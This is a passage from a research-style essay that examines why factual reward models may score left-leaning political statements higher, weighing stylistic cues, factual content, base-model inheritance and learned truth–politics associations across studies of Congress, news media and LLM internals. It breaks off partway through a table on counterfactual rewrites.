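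The study compares real news with fake news rather than left-leaning news with right-leaning news. Restyling could still have changed the political tone, since many Americans regard CNN as left of centre. Nobody seems to have checked whether these detectors also favour one political side.

Wu and colleagues responded by training a detector, SheepDog, to give the same verdict on an article and on restyled versions of it. SheepDog handles changes of outlet style fairly well, but Tahmasebi and colleagues later found that it lost 11.5 points on PolitiFact when real articles were reworded to sound negative and fake ones to sound positive.

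SheepDog and Llama erred in opposite directions on the same neutral articles. After neutral rewriting, the share of real PolitiFact articles that SheepDog recognised as real fell from 91 to 69 percent, while the share of fakes it caught rose from 88 to 98 percent. On neutral GossipCop articles, it called 93 percent of the real ones fake. SheepDog may have learned to associate rewriting by a language model, or some by-product of it, with fakery. A general rule that truth-trained models favour a neutral tone would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two detectors.

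### "Estate tax" and "death tax"

Opposing political sides use different terms for some of the same things, or roughly the same things. "Estate tax" and "death tax" are names for one American tax on inheritance, and "undocumented" and "illegal" can describe the same immigrants. No published study appears to have swapped such terms in otherwise identical sentences and compared the scores given by a reward model, a language-model judge or a fact-checking model.

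Language models can probably detect the difference. *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* (2020) split each word vector, the list of numbers that represents a word inside a model, into a part for what the term refers to and a part for its political connotation. In one set of vectors, "estate tax" and "death tax" had a similarity of 0.89 before the split, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. After the split, their similarity was 0.05 higher in the part for reference and 0.76 lower in the part for connotation. The results for "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" were less consistent, and in one set of vectors their connotation parts were slightly more similar than the original vectors.

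A model can represent a word's connotation without using it to score a text. People, however, do respond to loaded words. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites research showing that after the Associated Press, a news agency, stopped using "illegal immigrant", people whose local media relied on its stories became less supportive of restrictive immigration policies.

The closest political test of language models uses loaded questions. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested whether models correct false assumptions in questions about German parties, such as whether voters had noticed that the CDU/CSU opposes Ukraine's membership of the EU. The false assumption changes what the question asserts, whereas replacing "estate tax" with "death tax" would ideally change only the connotation.

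Even swapping only the loaded term would leave some ambiguity, because the two terms can differ in meaning. "Illegal aliens" includes people who don't work, unlike "undocumented workers". A sentence with "death tax" could also score lower for being less precise, because the tax applies only to large estates.

A factual reward model is also unlikely to learn to use loaded words as a shortcut from its own training data, which in the 2024 experiment contained almost no political content. If those models do score "death tax" lower, they most likely learned the association in pretraining, where the phrase appears mainly in the Republican-leaning language that *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) describes.

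## Whether left-leaning and right-leaning texts differ in these features

A reward model that prefers a certain style will favour one political side only if the two sides write differently. Studies of speeches, tweets and news suggest they do. In the United States, recent right-leaning text tends to contain less evidence-based language, fewer positive words and more absolute words, such as "always", than left-leaning text. But many of these differences are small, and some depend more on which party is in power or how far the speaker is from the political centre than on whether the speaker is on the left or right. No published study seems to compare how often the two sides hedge or use plain negation words, although both are central to the stylistic hypothesis.

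### Evidence-based language in the US Congress

In *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches* (2025), Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues scored 8 million speeches from 1879 to 2022 on whether their language was closer to evidence or to intuition. They started with 49 evidence words, such as "fact" and "proof", and 35 intuition words, such as "guess" and "believe". A model trained on the speeches gave every word a vector, with similar vectors for words that appear in similar contexts. Averaging these gave one vector for each word list and one for each passage $t$. The score, called evidence minus intuition or EMI, compares them:

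$$\text{EMI}(t) = z\big(\cos(v_t, v_E)\big) - z\big(\cos(v_t, v_I)\big)$$

Here $v_t$, $v_E$ and $v_I$ are the vectors for the passage, the evidence list and the intuition list. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and $z$ rescales each similarity to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A positive score means the passage is closer to the evidence words. The team checked the score on 592 human-rated passages, and it ranked an evidence-based passage above an intuition-based one 79 percent of the time.

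The two parties' scores mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.78, and both have declined since the mid-1970s. Their scores diverged in the last session studied, 2021–2022, when the median was −0.435 for Democrats and −0.753 for Republicans.

It is hard to predict from this gap how a reward model would score the two parties, because very different kinds of wording can lower the EMI score. The full intuition list, in a preprint of the study (Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues, 2024), includes hedging words ("guess", "suggest"), words of conviction ("belief") and accusations ("lie", "phony", "fake news"). Reward models trained on human preferences usually penalise hedges and often reward assertive phrasing, so they could penalise one speech and reward another with the same low EMI score.

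*Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia, 2026) looked at individual members, using a revised score that also includes ratings by three language models. The table shows how much higher or lower a Republican scores than a Democrat with the same values on the other variables.

| Texts | Other variables in the model | Republican difference |
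|---|---|---|
| Floor speeches, 1873–2024 | Chamber, ideological extremity, period | +0.063 |
| Floor speeches, 1873–2024 | The same, plus topic, gender and opposition status | +0.016 (not significant) |
| Floor speeches, 1973–2024 | The same, plus seniority, leadership posts and electoral record | −0.062 |
| Floor speeches and tweets, 2013–2022 | Chamber, opposition status, platform, period | −0.229 |

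Republicans have used less evidence-based language than Democrats in recent decades, but this is not true of the whole record. Which party uses more depends on the period and the other variables.

Being out of power makes a bigger difference than party, even in the most recent data. Being in the minority in one's chamber lowers the score by 0.434, and being in the party that opposes the president lowers it by another 0.416. A Democrat out of power in both respects therefore scores about 0.62 below a Republican in power in both. Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers in 2021–2022, so some of the Republican drop in that session probably came from being in opposition. In both parties, members with voting records further from the centre also scored lower.

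Members' tweets differ less by party. Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2023), in *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, used similar word lists on 4.5 million tweets from 2011 to 2022, but scored "belief-speaking" and "fact-speaking" separately. Both kinds of language became more common in both parties. In 2019–2022, the average belief-speaking score was 0.017 for Democrats and 0.012 for Republicans. The paper's effect sizes suggest a standard deviation of about 0.06 between accounts, so this gap is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The fact-speaking gap is larger, at 0.009 for Democrats and −0.003 for Republicans, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Democrats scored slightly higher on both, which a single score of evidence minus intuition would hide.

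Gaps of this size limit how much lean one feature can cause. If nothing else in a reward model's score differs between left-leaning and right-leaning texts or varies with the feature, the standardised lean equals the standardised gap in the feature times the correlation between the feature and the score. A gap of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.3 would give a lean of 0.075. The lean would reach 0.25 only if the score depended on that feature alone. Several features together could produce a larger lean.

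### German parties and American television

*German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (Saleth, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) applied a German version of the EMI score to 4.5 million tweets by politicians and 59,170 speeches in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2015 to 2025.

| Party | Tweets | Bundestag speeches |
|---|---|---|
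| Die Linke (left) | +0.049 | +0.051 |
| BSW (left) | not listed | −1.098 |
| Greens (centre-left) | +0.135 | +0.039 |
| SPD (centre-left) | −0.019 | +0.113 |
| FDP (liberal) | +0.011 | −0.110 |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | −0.041 | +0.108 |
| AfD (far right) | −0.268 | −0.473 |

According to the study's summary, right-leaning politicians consistently have the lowest scores, but the team counted only the AfD as right-leaning. The main centre-left and centre-right parties have almost the same score in parliament, at 0.113 and 0.108. The BSW, a left-wing party founded in 2024, has the lowest score there, although that score is based on only 153 speeches.

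Opposition status cannot fully explain the AfD's low score, since Die Linke was also in opposition for the whole period and scored above zero. The measure is rough. When people rated short passages from the speeches, individual raters barely agreed (0.14 for evidence and 0.16 for intuition, where 1 is perfect agreement), and only averages over several raters were reasonably reliable.

American television shows a larger gap between the sides. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, studied 408,464 news episodes from January 2013 to March 2025, which they cut into segments of about 800 words. GPT-4o labelled a sample of the segments, and a smaller network trained on those labels then handled the rest. These are the shares of segments with each kind of language on the three cable channels:

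| Channel | Inflammatory or derogatory language | Focus on fact-based reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News (conservative) | 33.6% | 16.6% |
| MSNBC (liberal) | 18.1% | 32.9% |
| CNN (moderately liberal) | 10.5% | 49.4% |

Fox was also the most partisan of the three, so the table partly compares strongly partisan television with milder television. Dutta and colleagues predicted each segment's political slant, on a scale from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), from eight features. Six of these record which party a segment supports, criticises or blames, and the other two are the stylistic features in the table. Reinforcing Republican viewpoints moved the prediction 17.1 points to the right. Inflammatory language moved it by only 1.2 points, and fact-based reporting by almost nothing. Once the six party features are included, the two stylistic features add very little information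 about which side a segment is on.

Fact-based reporting fell on MSNBC and CNN during the first Trump presidency, while on Fox it declined steadily under presidents of both parties. The drop on MSNBC and CNN resembles a pattern in Congress, where members use less evidence-based language when they are in opposition.

Using these figures to study evaluators is somewhat circular, because they rely on GPT-4o's labels of what counts as fact-based. If language models tend to rate a left-leaning register as more factual, their labels could create a false gap or exaggerate a real one. Dutta and colleagues repeated the main analyses with four other language models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, which earlier studies had described as conservative, and found the same patterns. On 250 segments, GPT-4o's labels also agreed with those of three human raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other,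 though the team concedes that the raters might have a liberal bias too. The revised EMI score for Congress has a similar weakness because it includes language-model ratings, but the original score is based only on word vectors.

### Hyperpartisan news from the left and the right

In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) found that left-wing and right-wing news can be very similar in style. They used 1,627 articles that BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked. The articles came from three mainstream publishers, three hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) publishers on the left and three on the right.

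To compare the groups, the team adapted Unmasking, a method for deciding whether two texts have the same author. A classifier is trained to distinguish two sets of texts, then repeatedly retrained after the features that helped it most are removed. Its accuracy collapses after several rounds if the sets differ only in a few superficial habits, but declines more slowly if they differ throughout. By this test, hyperpartisan left and right articles were much more similar to each other than either was to mainstream articles. A separate classifier using only style distinguished hyperpartisan from mainstream articles fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.78.

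This evidence suggests that an evaluator that had learned to prefer the style of mainstream news would mark down both extremes by similar amounts and show little political lean. The finding that extreme members of both American parties use less evidence-based language is consistent with this. The evaluator would lean left only if the right-leaning texts were further from the mainstream than the left-leaning ones. That may be true of television, where Fox is further from neutral than MSNBC, and of German tweets, where the AfD scores far below every other party.

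But the result doesn't rule out a stylistic cause for the lean. Two groups can be closer to each other than to a third and still differ slightly but consistently. Such a difference could cause a modest lean and still go unnoticed in a comparison of whole writing styles. The study also covers only nine publishers, so one newsroom's habits could have affected the result for its whole side.

### Positive, absolute and negative words

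The best-known study of tone, *Conservatives report, but liberals display, greater happiness* (2015) by Wojcik, Hovasapian and colleagues, found that liberals used more positive emotional language than conservatives. Its congressional data covered 18 years and more than 432 million words, according to Murdock of the University of California's newsroom. The researchers also analysed 47,000 tweets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Political liberals exhibit more happiness than conservatives, UCI study finds* (2015). In the 2013 Congressional Record, greater conservatism went with a "small but significant" decrease in positive words, according to Pacific Standard's *Happiness*.

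In 2013, Democrats held the presidency and the Senate, so they may have sounded more cheerful that year because they were in power. This is less likely to explain the results of the whole study, because its eighteen years of speeches include several changes of control. Tone also changes over time. *United States politicians' tone became more negative with 2016 primary campaigns* (Külz, Spitz and colleagues, 2023) analysed 24 million quotations from 18,627 politicians between 2008 and 2020 and found the shift described in its title. A party difference from 2013 may therefore no longer hold in the text that newer language models train on.

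News outlets differ in tone as well. *Publishing patterns reflect political polarization in news media* (2021) used a program that counts words in fixed categories, such as emotion or time, to compare right-leaning outlets with a combined group of centre and left-leaning ones. Of the six categories that best separated the groups, right-leaning outlets more often used emotional words in general, negative emotional words, and absolute words such as "always" and "never". The other group more often used words for hearing, words for perception and past-tense verbs.

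Of the differences in political writing, the one in absolute words most closely matches a possible cue in the truthfulness datasets, where some false statements use sweeping wording. A factual reward model that learned to score such wording lower would tend to score the left-leaning news articles higher. A model trained on human preferences could instead score the right-leaning articles higher if its preference for assertive phrasing extends to absolute words.

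However, combining centre and left-leaning outlets makes the comparison ambiguous. If partisan news differs in style mainly from mainstream news, as Potthast and colleagues found, right-leaning outlets would stand out from a group that includes the mainstream even if left-wing partisan outlets wrote the same way. Genre could also explain some of the difference, because past-tense verbs and words for hearing are typical of reports about what someone did or said, whereas opinion pieces tend to make more general claims.

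The study counts "never" as an absolute word, so it measures a small part of negation, but it does not show whether right-leaning outlets use "not" and "no" more often.

### Partisan phrases

Specific phrases identify a speaker's party more clearly than general tone does, at least within one kind of text. Dutta and colleagues tested a standard method that learns which two-word phrases in congressional speeches go with a liberal or conservative voting record. Its predictions for members of Congress had a correlation of 0.85 with their ideology scores, but its predictions for television had a correlation of only 0.225 with human ratings of slant. A reward model that learned partisan phrases from one kind of text might likewise show a lean on speeches and almost none on television transcripts.

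They also tried a measure by the economists Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Matt Taddy. It estimates the chance that a listener with no prior information would correctly guess a speaker's party from a short passage. If both parties used the same words at the same rates, the listener would be right half the time. On the television segments, this measure had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ratings.

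Word choice reflects subject matter as well as style. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning and right-leaning documents in the data used to train language models overlap heavily in topic, but the left-leaning ones contain more about minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones more about taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A phrase counter would classify "affordable housing" as left-wing language even in a neutral report.

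Comparing texts on the same topic only partly separates style from content. *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches* (Card, Chang et al., 2022) found that the parties' speeches about immigration differed in how often they used positive frames, such as families, and negative frames, such as crime. Talking about crime makes a speech sound more negative, but it also changes what the speech claims. An evaluator that preferred a speech about families might be responding to its tone or its claims.

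### A feature count on nine TwinViews pairs

The 2024 experiment used political statements written by GPT-3.5, and these may not share the habits of politicians or journalists. Fulay and colleagues printed nine of the 13,855 pairs in their TwinViews dataset, few enough to count by hand:

| Feature | Left-leaning statements | Right-leaning statements |
|---|---|---|
| Negation words ("not", "no", "never") | 0 | 0 |
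| Hedges | 0 | 0 |
| "Should" | 5 | 7 |
| Negative verbs ("undermine", "distort", "waste", "discourages") | 0 | 4 |
| Absolute words ("all", "only") | 2 | 1 |
| References to studies, experts or official sources | 0 | 0 |
| Total words | 123 | 114 |

Nine pairs can illustrate the method but can't prove anything about the dataset. The clearest difference is in negative verbs, but these appear in only three of the pairs. If each of those three were equally likely to have them on either side, all three would fall on the same side a quarter of the time. The zeros are also weak evidence. If a quarter of all right-leaning statements contained a negation word, a random sample of nine would still contain no negation words about 8 percent of the time.

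The count also depends on what qualifies as negative. "Reduce" appears once on each side, in a right-leaning call to reduce regulations and a left-leaning one to reduce traffic congestion. The left-leaning statements have no negative verbs by the definition above, but they mention five problems: racism, excessive use of force, inequality, congestion and pollution. The right-leaning ones contain one similar noun, "dependency". Adding such nouns to the verbs gives five negative items on each side, so a simple sentiment count could show no difference. However, the negative words usually describe something a policy would fix in the left-leaning statements and harm a policy would cause in the right-leaning ones.

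If the full dataset resembles these pairs, plain negation, hedging and cited authority could contribute almost nothing to the lean, whatever weight a reward model gives them. A general response to negative wording, including verbs such as "undermine", would be a more promising explanation. The more frequent use of "should" in right-leaning texts is harder to interpret. The word appears in none of the true and false statements that Fulay and colleagues printed, so training on such data would teach a model little about it directly.

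Nobody appears to have published a comparison of style between the left-leaning and right-leaning statements in TwinViews. The dataset is public, and a word-counting script could cover all 13,855 pairs in minutes. With that many pairs, a feature that occurs in about 20 percent of statements would show a detectable difference if the two sides differed by about one percentage point. The threshold may be somewhat higher because many of the statements are near-duplicates.

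## Explanations other than style

The left-leaning statements in the 2024 experiment may have scored higher for reasons unrelated to how they were worded. They may make better-supported claims, or the reward models may have kept opinions from their base model, the pretrained language model from which developers build a reward model. Training on facts may also have strengthened a link between truth and one political side that the base model had already learned. These explanations predict different things:

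| Explanation | Where the lean should appear | What should change the lean | Expected effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stylistic cue | Wherever the two sides differ in that cue | Different training data | Little change, or a smaller lean |
| Factual content | Statements that evidence can support or refute | Different political statements | A larger lean, because the model knows more |
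| Inherited opinions | Topics on which the base model favours one side | A different base model | Depends on the base model's opinions |
| Association with truth | Ideas and vocabulary that the base model links to reliable text | A different base model or different pretraining text | A larger lean, if larger models represent politics better |

### Accuracy on the left and the right

By most measures, American conservatives share more unreliable material online than liberals do. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 presidential election. According to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, Twitter was 4.4 times as likely to suspend pro-Trump users as pro-Biden users, but the pro-Trump users had shared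 far more links to untrustworthy sites.

The people who decide which sites are untrustworthy may lean left themselves, so the researchers also used ratings from a politically balanced sample of 970 Republicans and Democrats, according to Reason. The difference remained, and according to Slashdot it remained even with ratings from Republicans alone. Politicians show a similar gap. By one set of site ratings used in *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* (2022), untrustworthy sites made up 11.3 percent of the links that congressional Republicans posted in 2020–2022, up from 5.9 percent in 2016–2018. The Democrats' share stayed below 1 percent.

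Site ratings are a crude measure because unreliable sites also publish true stories. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) looked at individual posts instead. It used Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users propose corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

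Republicans had written 60 percent of the posts that attracted a proposed note, and 10.4 percent of the notes on their posts were approved, compared with 6.8 percent for Democrats. With 1.5 times as many proposed notes and an approval rate 1.5 times as high, Republicans had 2.3 times as many posts with an approved note. Posting volume does not explain the gap, because Democrats wrote the larger share of a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts.

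Renault and colleagues also considered whether Democrats dominate Community Notes and target their opponents. In that case, requiring cross-party agreement should have reduced the Republican share among approved notes, but the share rose from 60 to 70 percent. This is good evidence against one-sided rating, but agreement between the parties is still an imperfect test of truth. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. Users submitted more than 50 corrections, and none reached the required agreement. The system can therefore miss falsehoods that one side is determined to defend, so the figure of 2.3 may be too high or too low.

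These figures are only indirect evidence about a reward model's lean, because they describe what people post, while GPT-3.5 wrote the statements in the 2024 test. Many of those statements are recommendations. "A woman should have the right to choose whether to have an abortion" has no settled truth value, and neither does the statement paired with it, that abortion should be illegal, so accuracy can't directly explain why one of them scores higher.

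Factual accuracy could still have an indirect effect, because many recommendations come with a factual reason. One right-leaning statement calls for fewer regulations on businesses "to promote innovation and economic growth", and its left-leaning partner calls for more "to protect consumers and the environment". A reward model might score the implied claim about what regulation does and ignore the recommendation. Other pairs are mostly factual on both sides. In one, a statement claims that clean energy investment will create jobs, and its partner claims that clean energy subsidies distort the market. Economists could study either claim, although both could easily be true.

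If factual content caused most of the lean, the lean should be largest where the evidence most clearly favours one side. The topic results don't fit this well. The factual reward models leaned left much more strongly on labour unions than on climate change, although the scientific consensus on climate change is far stronger than any consensus on unions. Health had the largest Republican share of posts with approved notes, at 82 percent, yet the same reward models had almost no lean on healthcare. The health comparison is rough, since misleading posts about health and statements about how to pay for healthcare can have little in common.

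### Opinions inherited from the base model

The best evidence that base models affect reward models comes from Christian and colleagues, who studied ten leading reward models built from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each reward model's score for every entry in its vocabulary. This way, they didn't have to choose the answers in advance and could see which answer each reward model would most encourage.

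The researchers used word lists compiled by psychologists to turn the scores into a measure of values. One list divides 263 words into agency (words for individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (words for relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). Across 27 positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations.

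The researchers also asked 27 negative questions, such as ones about "the worst thing ever", and the pattern reversed. A reward model that only favoured the word "love" would score it highly for both kinds of question, so the reversal suggests that the model was responding to the word's meaning. On a second list, of 2,040 moral words, Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, whether the question was positive or negative. That looks more like a preference for the words themselves.

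To find out where the agency–communion difference came from, Christian and colleagues went back to the language models. Gemma and Llama already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to these words as answers, both before and after instruction training. The researchers then treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. Rearranging the formula for the end point of reinforcement learning gives the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2:

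$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ is a constant for each question. If Gemma answered "Freedom" 10 percent of the time and Llama 30 percent, the reward for that answer at $\beta = 1$ would be log 3 ≈ 1.10 plus the constant. The raw formula gives extreme values to words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers weighted each log ratio by the word's average probability in the two models. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma and a Llama model, the score for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

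They also trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. In other runs, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap. Reward models built from Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a training method designed to preserve more of the base model.

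Fulay's team used far less training data than Christian and colleagues. Each of its runs used either about 1,600 pairs of generated facts or probably about 8,000 pairs from TruthfulQA, and the models saw each pair once. The smallest run by Christian and colleagues used 13,000 pairs, and the model saw each pair twice. If base models have political preferences that affect reward models in the same way, such short training on facts is unlikely to have removed them.

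Inheritance would also explain why four very different datasets gave similar results, since every factual reward model started from Pythia and could have kept the same preferences. Elle's results suggest that different base models may share some preferences too. Overall match with people's opinions varied widely between reward models, from 0.732 to 0.930 on one dataset, where 1 is a perfect match. But the seven models tended to match the same demographic groups better, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Similar pretraining text or similar human raters could produce that pattern.

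A serious problem with the simplest version of this explanation is that base models tend to lean right before any further training, so a reward model that kept its base model's opinions should also lean right. Those opinions also don't automatically become scores, because the final layer starts with random weights. For the explanation to hold, training on facts has to connect the score to something in the base model that favours the left.

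### Political directions inside language models

Training on facts could pick up strong political signals that researchers have found inside language models. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three chat models for a statement by each of 552 American politicians. They recorded the models' internal activity just before each statement began, then trained linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the recorded values, to predict how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was. The best probe in each model reached a rank correlation of about 0.85. More flexible, non-linear probes did hardly any better.

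The prompts differed only in the politician's name, so stylistic differences between liberal and conservative text can't explain the result. The models must have associated the names with political positions. The same probes also predicted the slant of news outlets when the models imitated those outlets, with a correlation of about 0.80 for Llama 2. A language model can therefore represent political position more abstractly than as a set of typical words.

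Tam's work on tweets by members of Congress shows where in the network this kind of signal forms. In the first few of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, a probe barely distinguished the parties, and she thinks it had little more than surface word cues to use. Its AUC then rose steadily and passed 0.92 at layer 14. A simpler method, using the direction from the average Democratic state to the average Republican state, reached only 0.715 at layer 18, compared with about 0.94 for the trained probe. Partisanship therefore probably occupies several dimensions. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise learns a separate direction for each of several political dimensions, because a single left–right axis can mix up different concepts.

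The partisan direction identified in *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) mixes style with policy. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into more interpretable features, to see what contributed to the partisan score. Some features responded to policy content, such as advocacy on abortion and guns. Another responded to formal writing with numbered points and cited sources, whatever the topic. Of the 20 tweets that activated this feature most, 18 were by Republicans.

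This formal style moved the partisan score about 0.03 towards the Republican side, roughly a fifth of the gap between the average scores of Democratic and Republican tweets. A reward model that favoured formal, sourced writing could therefore lean slightly right along this direction, whereas one would expect it to lean left if such writing were typical of the left. But tweets by members of Congress are a narrow sample, and formal writing may have different political associations elsewhere.

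Tam also compared the model before and after Meta trained it to be a helpful assistant. The base version took the left's side on some topics and the right's on others. It continued a sentence about abortion access by calling it "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The assistant version gave balanced summaries, although the partisan direction was still there. Pythia models have had no assistant training, so they are more like the base version. Opinions that vary by topic might help explain why the factual reward models leaned left on unions and right on the death penalty, but they don't explain why the models leaned left overall.

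### How training on truth could favour one side

Fulay suggests that models already associate truth with one political side, which would fill this gap. Pretraining data includes encyclopedias, scientific articles, rumours and advertisements, and a model may learn from it to represent how reliable a text seems. If left-leaning ideas or terms appeared more often in reliable text, the model would associate them with reliability. Training on facts about rivers and planets would then strengthen the model's response to text that seems reliable, and left-leaning statements would score higher as a side effect.

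The link could be quite weak. Suppose we rescale the model's internal states so that they vary equally in every direction. The standardised lean is then

$$d = d_{\max}\cos\theta$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the gap between left and right along the direction that separates them best, and $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and the one the reward model uses for its score. For congressional tweets, Tam measured a gap of 1.94. If the test statements were as easy to separate, a cosine of 0.1 would produce a standardised lean of 0.19, even though the two directions would be about 84 degrees apart. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in one direction or the other, which would give a lean of only 0.03. So the link would have to be stronger than chance, but most of the truth score could still have nothing to do with politics.

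The association explanation falls between style and content. It resembles style because the reward model would be responding to what an idea is associated with, not to whether the statement is true, so it could apply even to a recommendation that is neither true nor false. But it also resembles content because the model could be responding to the position itself, in which case a statement in favour of unions might score higher however it was worded. If the association were mainly with vocabulary, such as the terms that academics use for immigrants, changing those terms would reduce the lean. The explanation would then be hard to distinguish from a stylistic one, except that the political association would come from pretraining and not from a cue in the truthfulness dataset.

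In the closest experiment, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026, *Persona Perspectives*) trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B. The training statements came from uncontroversial Wikipedia articles, in pairs that differed only slightly. For example, one statement called *2001: A Space Odyssey* a science fiction film and the other called it a romantic comedy. The researchers then applied the classifiers to 360 statements on disputed subjects such as election fraud and climate change, while the language model played either a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican.

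The truth ratings changed with the role the model was told to play, in the expected political direction. Since the statements were the same in both roles, their style can't have caused the change. A score learned from plain facts can therefore respond to politics through the model's internal viewpoint. But reward models aren't normally told to play a partisan, so the result shows only that this effect is possible.

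Another result from the same study counts against a built-in link. Kozlowski and colleagues placed 9,493 common words on two scales inside the model, one from liberal to conservative and one from bad to good. With no role assigned, the scales were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Each partisan role produced a strong correlation, with its own side closer to "good". Goodness isn't the same as truth, and Pythia might differ from Llama, but a model that already favoured liberal ideas should probably have shown some correlation. Telling the model to act as "a helpful AI assistant" raised the correlation to 0.21, so even a bland prompt can change the result. The 2024 training prompts, such as "Can you tell me a true statement?", might also have evoked a particular viewpoint, although nobody has tested this.

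A model's representation of truth can also involve more than one direction, so training may not simply strengthen or weaken it. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, because the model represented truth and negation in a shared two-dimensional space. In the paper's own experiments on small language models, a single direction captured less of the available truth signal when a model had learned fewer of the facts. A small Pythia model may therefore learn a score that depends on many things besides truth, including negation and political associations.

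### What growth with model size suggests

The political lean usually grew with the size of the reward model, which simple cues do not easily explain. Even a 160-million-parameter model can recognise "not", and with no other information, models of any size should give the word the same weight. A larger model encodes more facts and should rely on the cue less. If simple cues caused the lean, it should therefore stay the same or shrink as models get larger.

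All three rival explanations are consistent with a political lean that grows with model size. A larger model can check more of the factual claims in a political statement. It can also represent each side's positions more clearly, which would strengthen any association between politics and truth. As for inheritance, Christian and colleagues found a gap between "Freedom" and "Love" that grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model.

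Chat models show a similar trend, although their developers didn't train them on truth alone. Exler and colleagues found it with German voting advice. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models consistently moved towards libertarian-left positions, by amounts that varied between languages and model families. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that recent models also lean left or towards the centre when asked to predict parliamentary votes. The cause of the lean in factual reward models may therefore not be specific to truthfulness datasets. But most of these chat models have had assistant training, which could cause a left lean by itself.

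Small models may also show little political lean because they don't understand the statements well. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) proposes this for the smallest Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, whose near-neutral results on a political test may reflect a weak response to the content of the questions rather than moderate views. The same could be true of the smallest Pythia model.

The increase in political lean with model size is weaker evidence against complex stylistic cues than against simple ones. Recognising a measured tone or the register of a public health agency takes more ability than counting negation words, and larger models are probably better at it. Reliance on such cues could therefore grow with size for the same reason as an association between politics and truth.

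The trend with model size is also uncertain, because the team used LoRA only for the two larger models, and LoRA may preserve more of what a model learned in pretraining than full training does. An inherited lean could therefore be stronger at 2.8 billion parameters than at 160 million even if size had no effect. Comparing the 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameter models is fairer, because the team trained both with the same LoRA settings, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

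## Changing one feature at a time by rewriting and paraphrase

Rewording a political statement without changing its position can test whether a factual reward model is responding to style or content. The score should change if the model gave the statement a low score because of its wording, and stay about the same if the model was responding to the position or the facts. A language model can now easily produce thousands of such rewordings, but the test works only if they preserve the content.

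### What a hedge, a citation or a loaded term changes

A counterfactual rewrite changes one chosen feature of a text and, ideally, nothing else. Some features in the stylistic hypothesis can't be changed alone because they are part of what the text claims. A hedge weakens the claim, and a loaded term can bring in an assumption. Citing an institution adds the claim that the institution said so, along with some evidence that the original claim is true.

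*Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) describes the same problem in research papers, where stronger results justify stronger claims, so a count of confident phrases partly measures how good the results were. In politics, too, the side with better evidence on a topic has good reason to hedge less and cite more.

Each of the three features has its own test. A hedge is purely stylistic only if nothing could make one version true and the other false. (For a recommendation, the same action must satisfy both versions.) A citation is purely stylistic only if it leaves the reader with the same evidence. A loaded term is purely stylistic only if it refers to the same people or things as the neutral term. The table applies all three tests to three invented rewrites.

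| Original | Rewrite | Same truth conditions? | Same evidence? | Same referent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher minimum wage costs jobs. | A higher minimum wage may cost jobs. | No | Yes | Yes |
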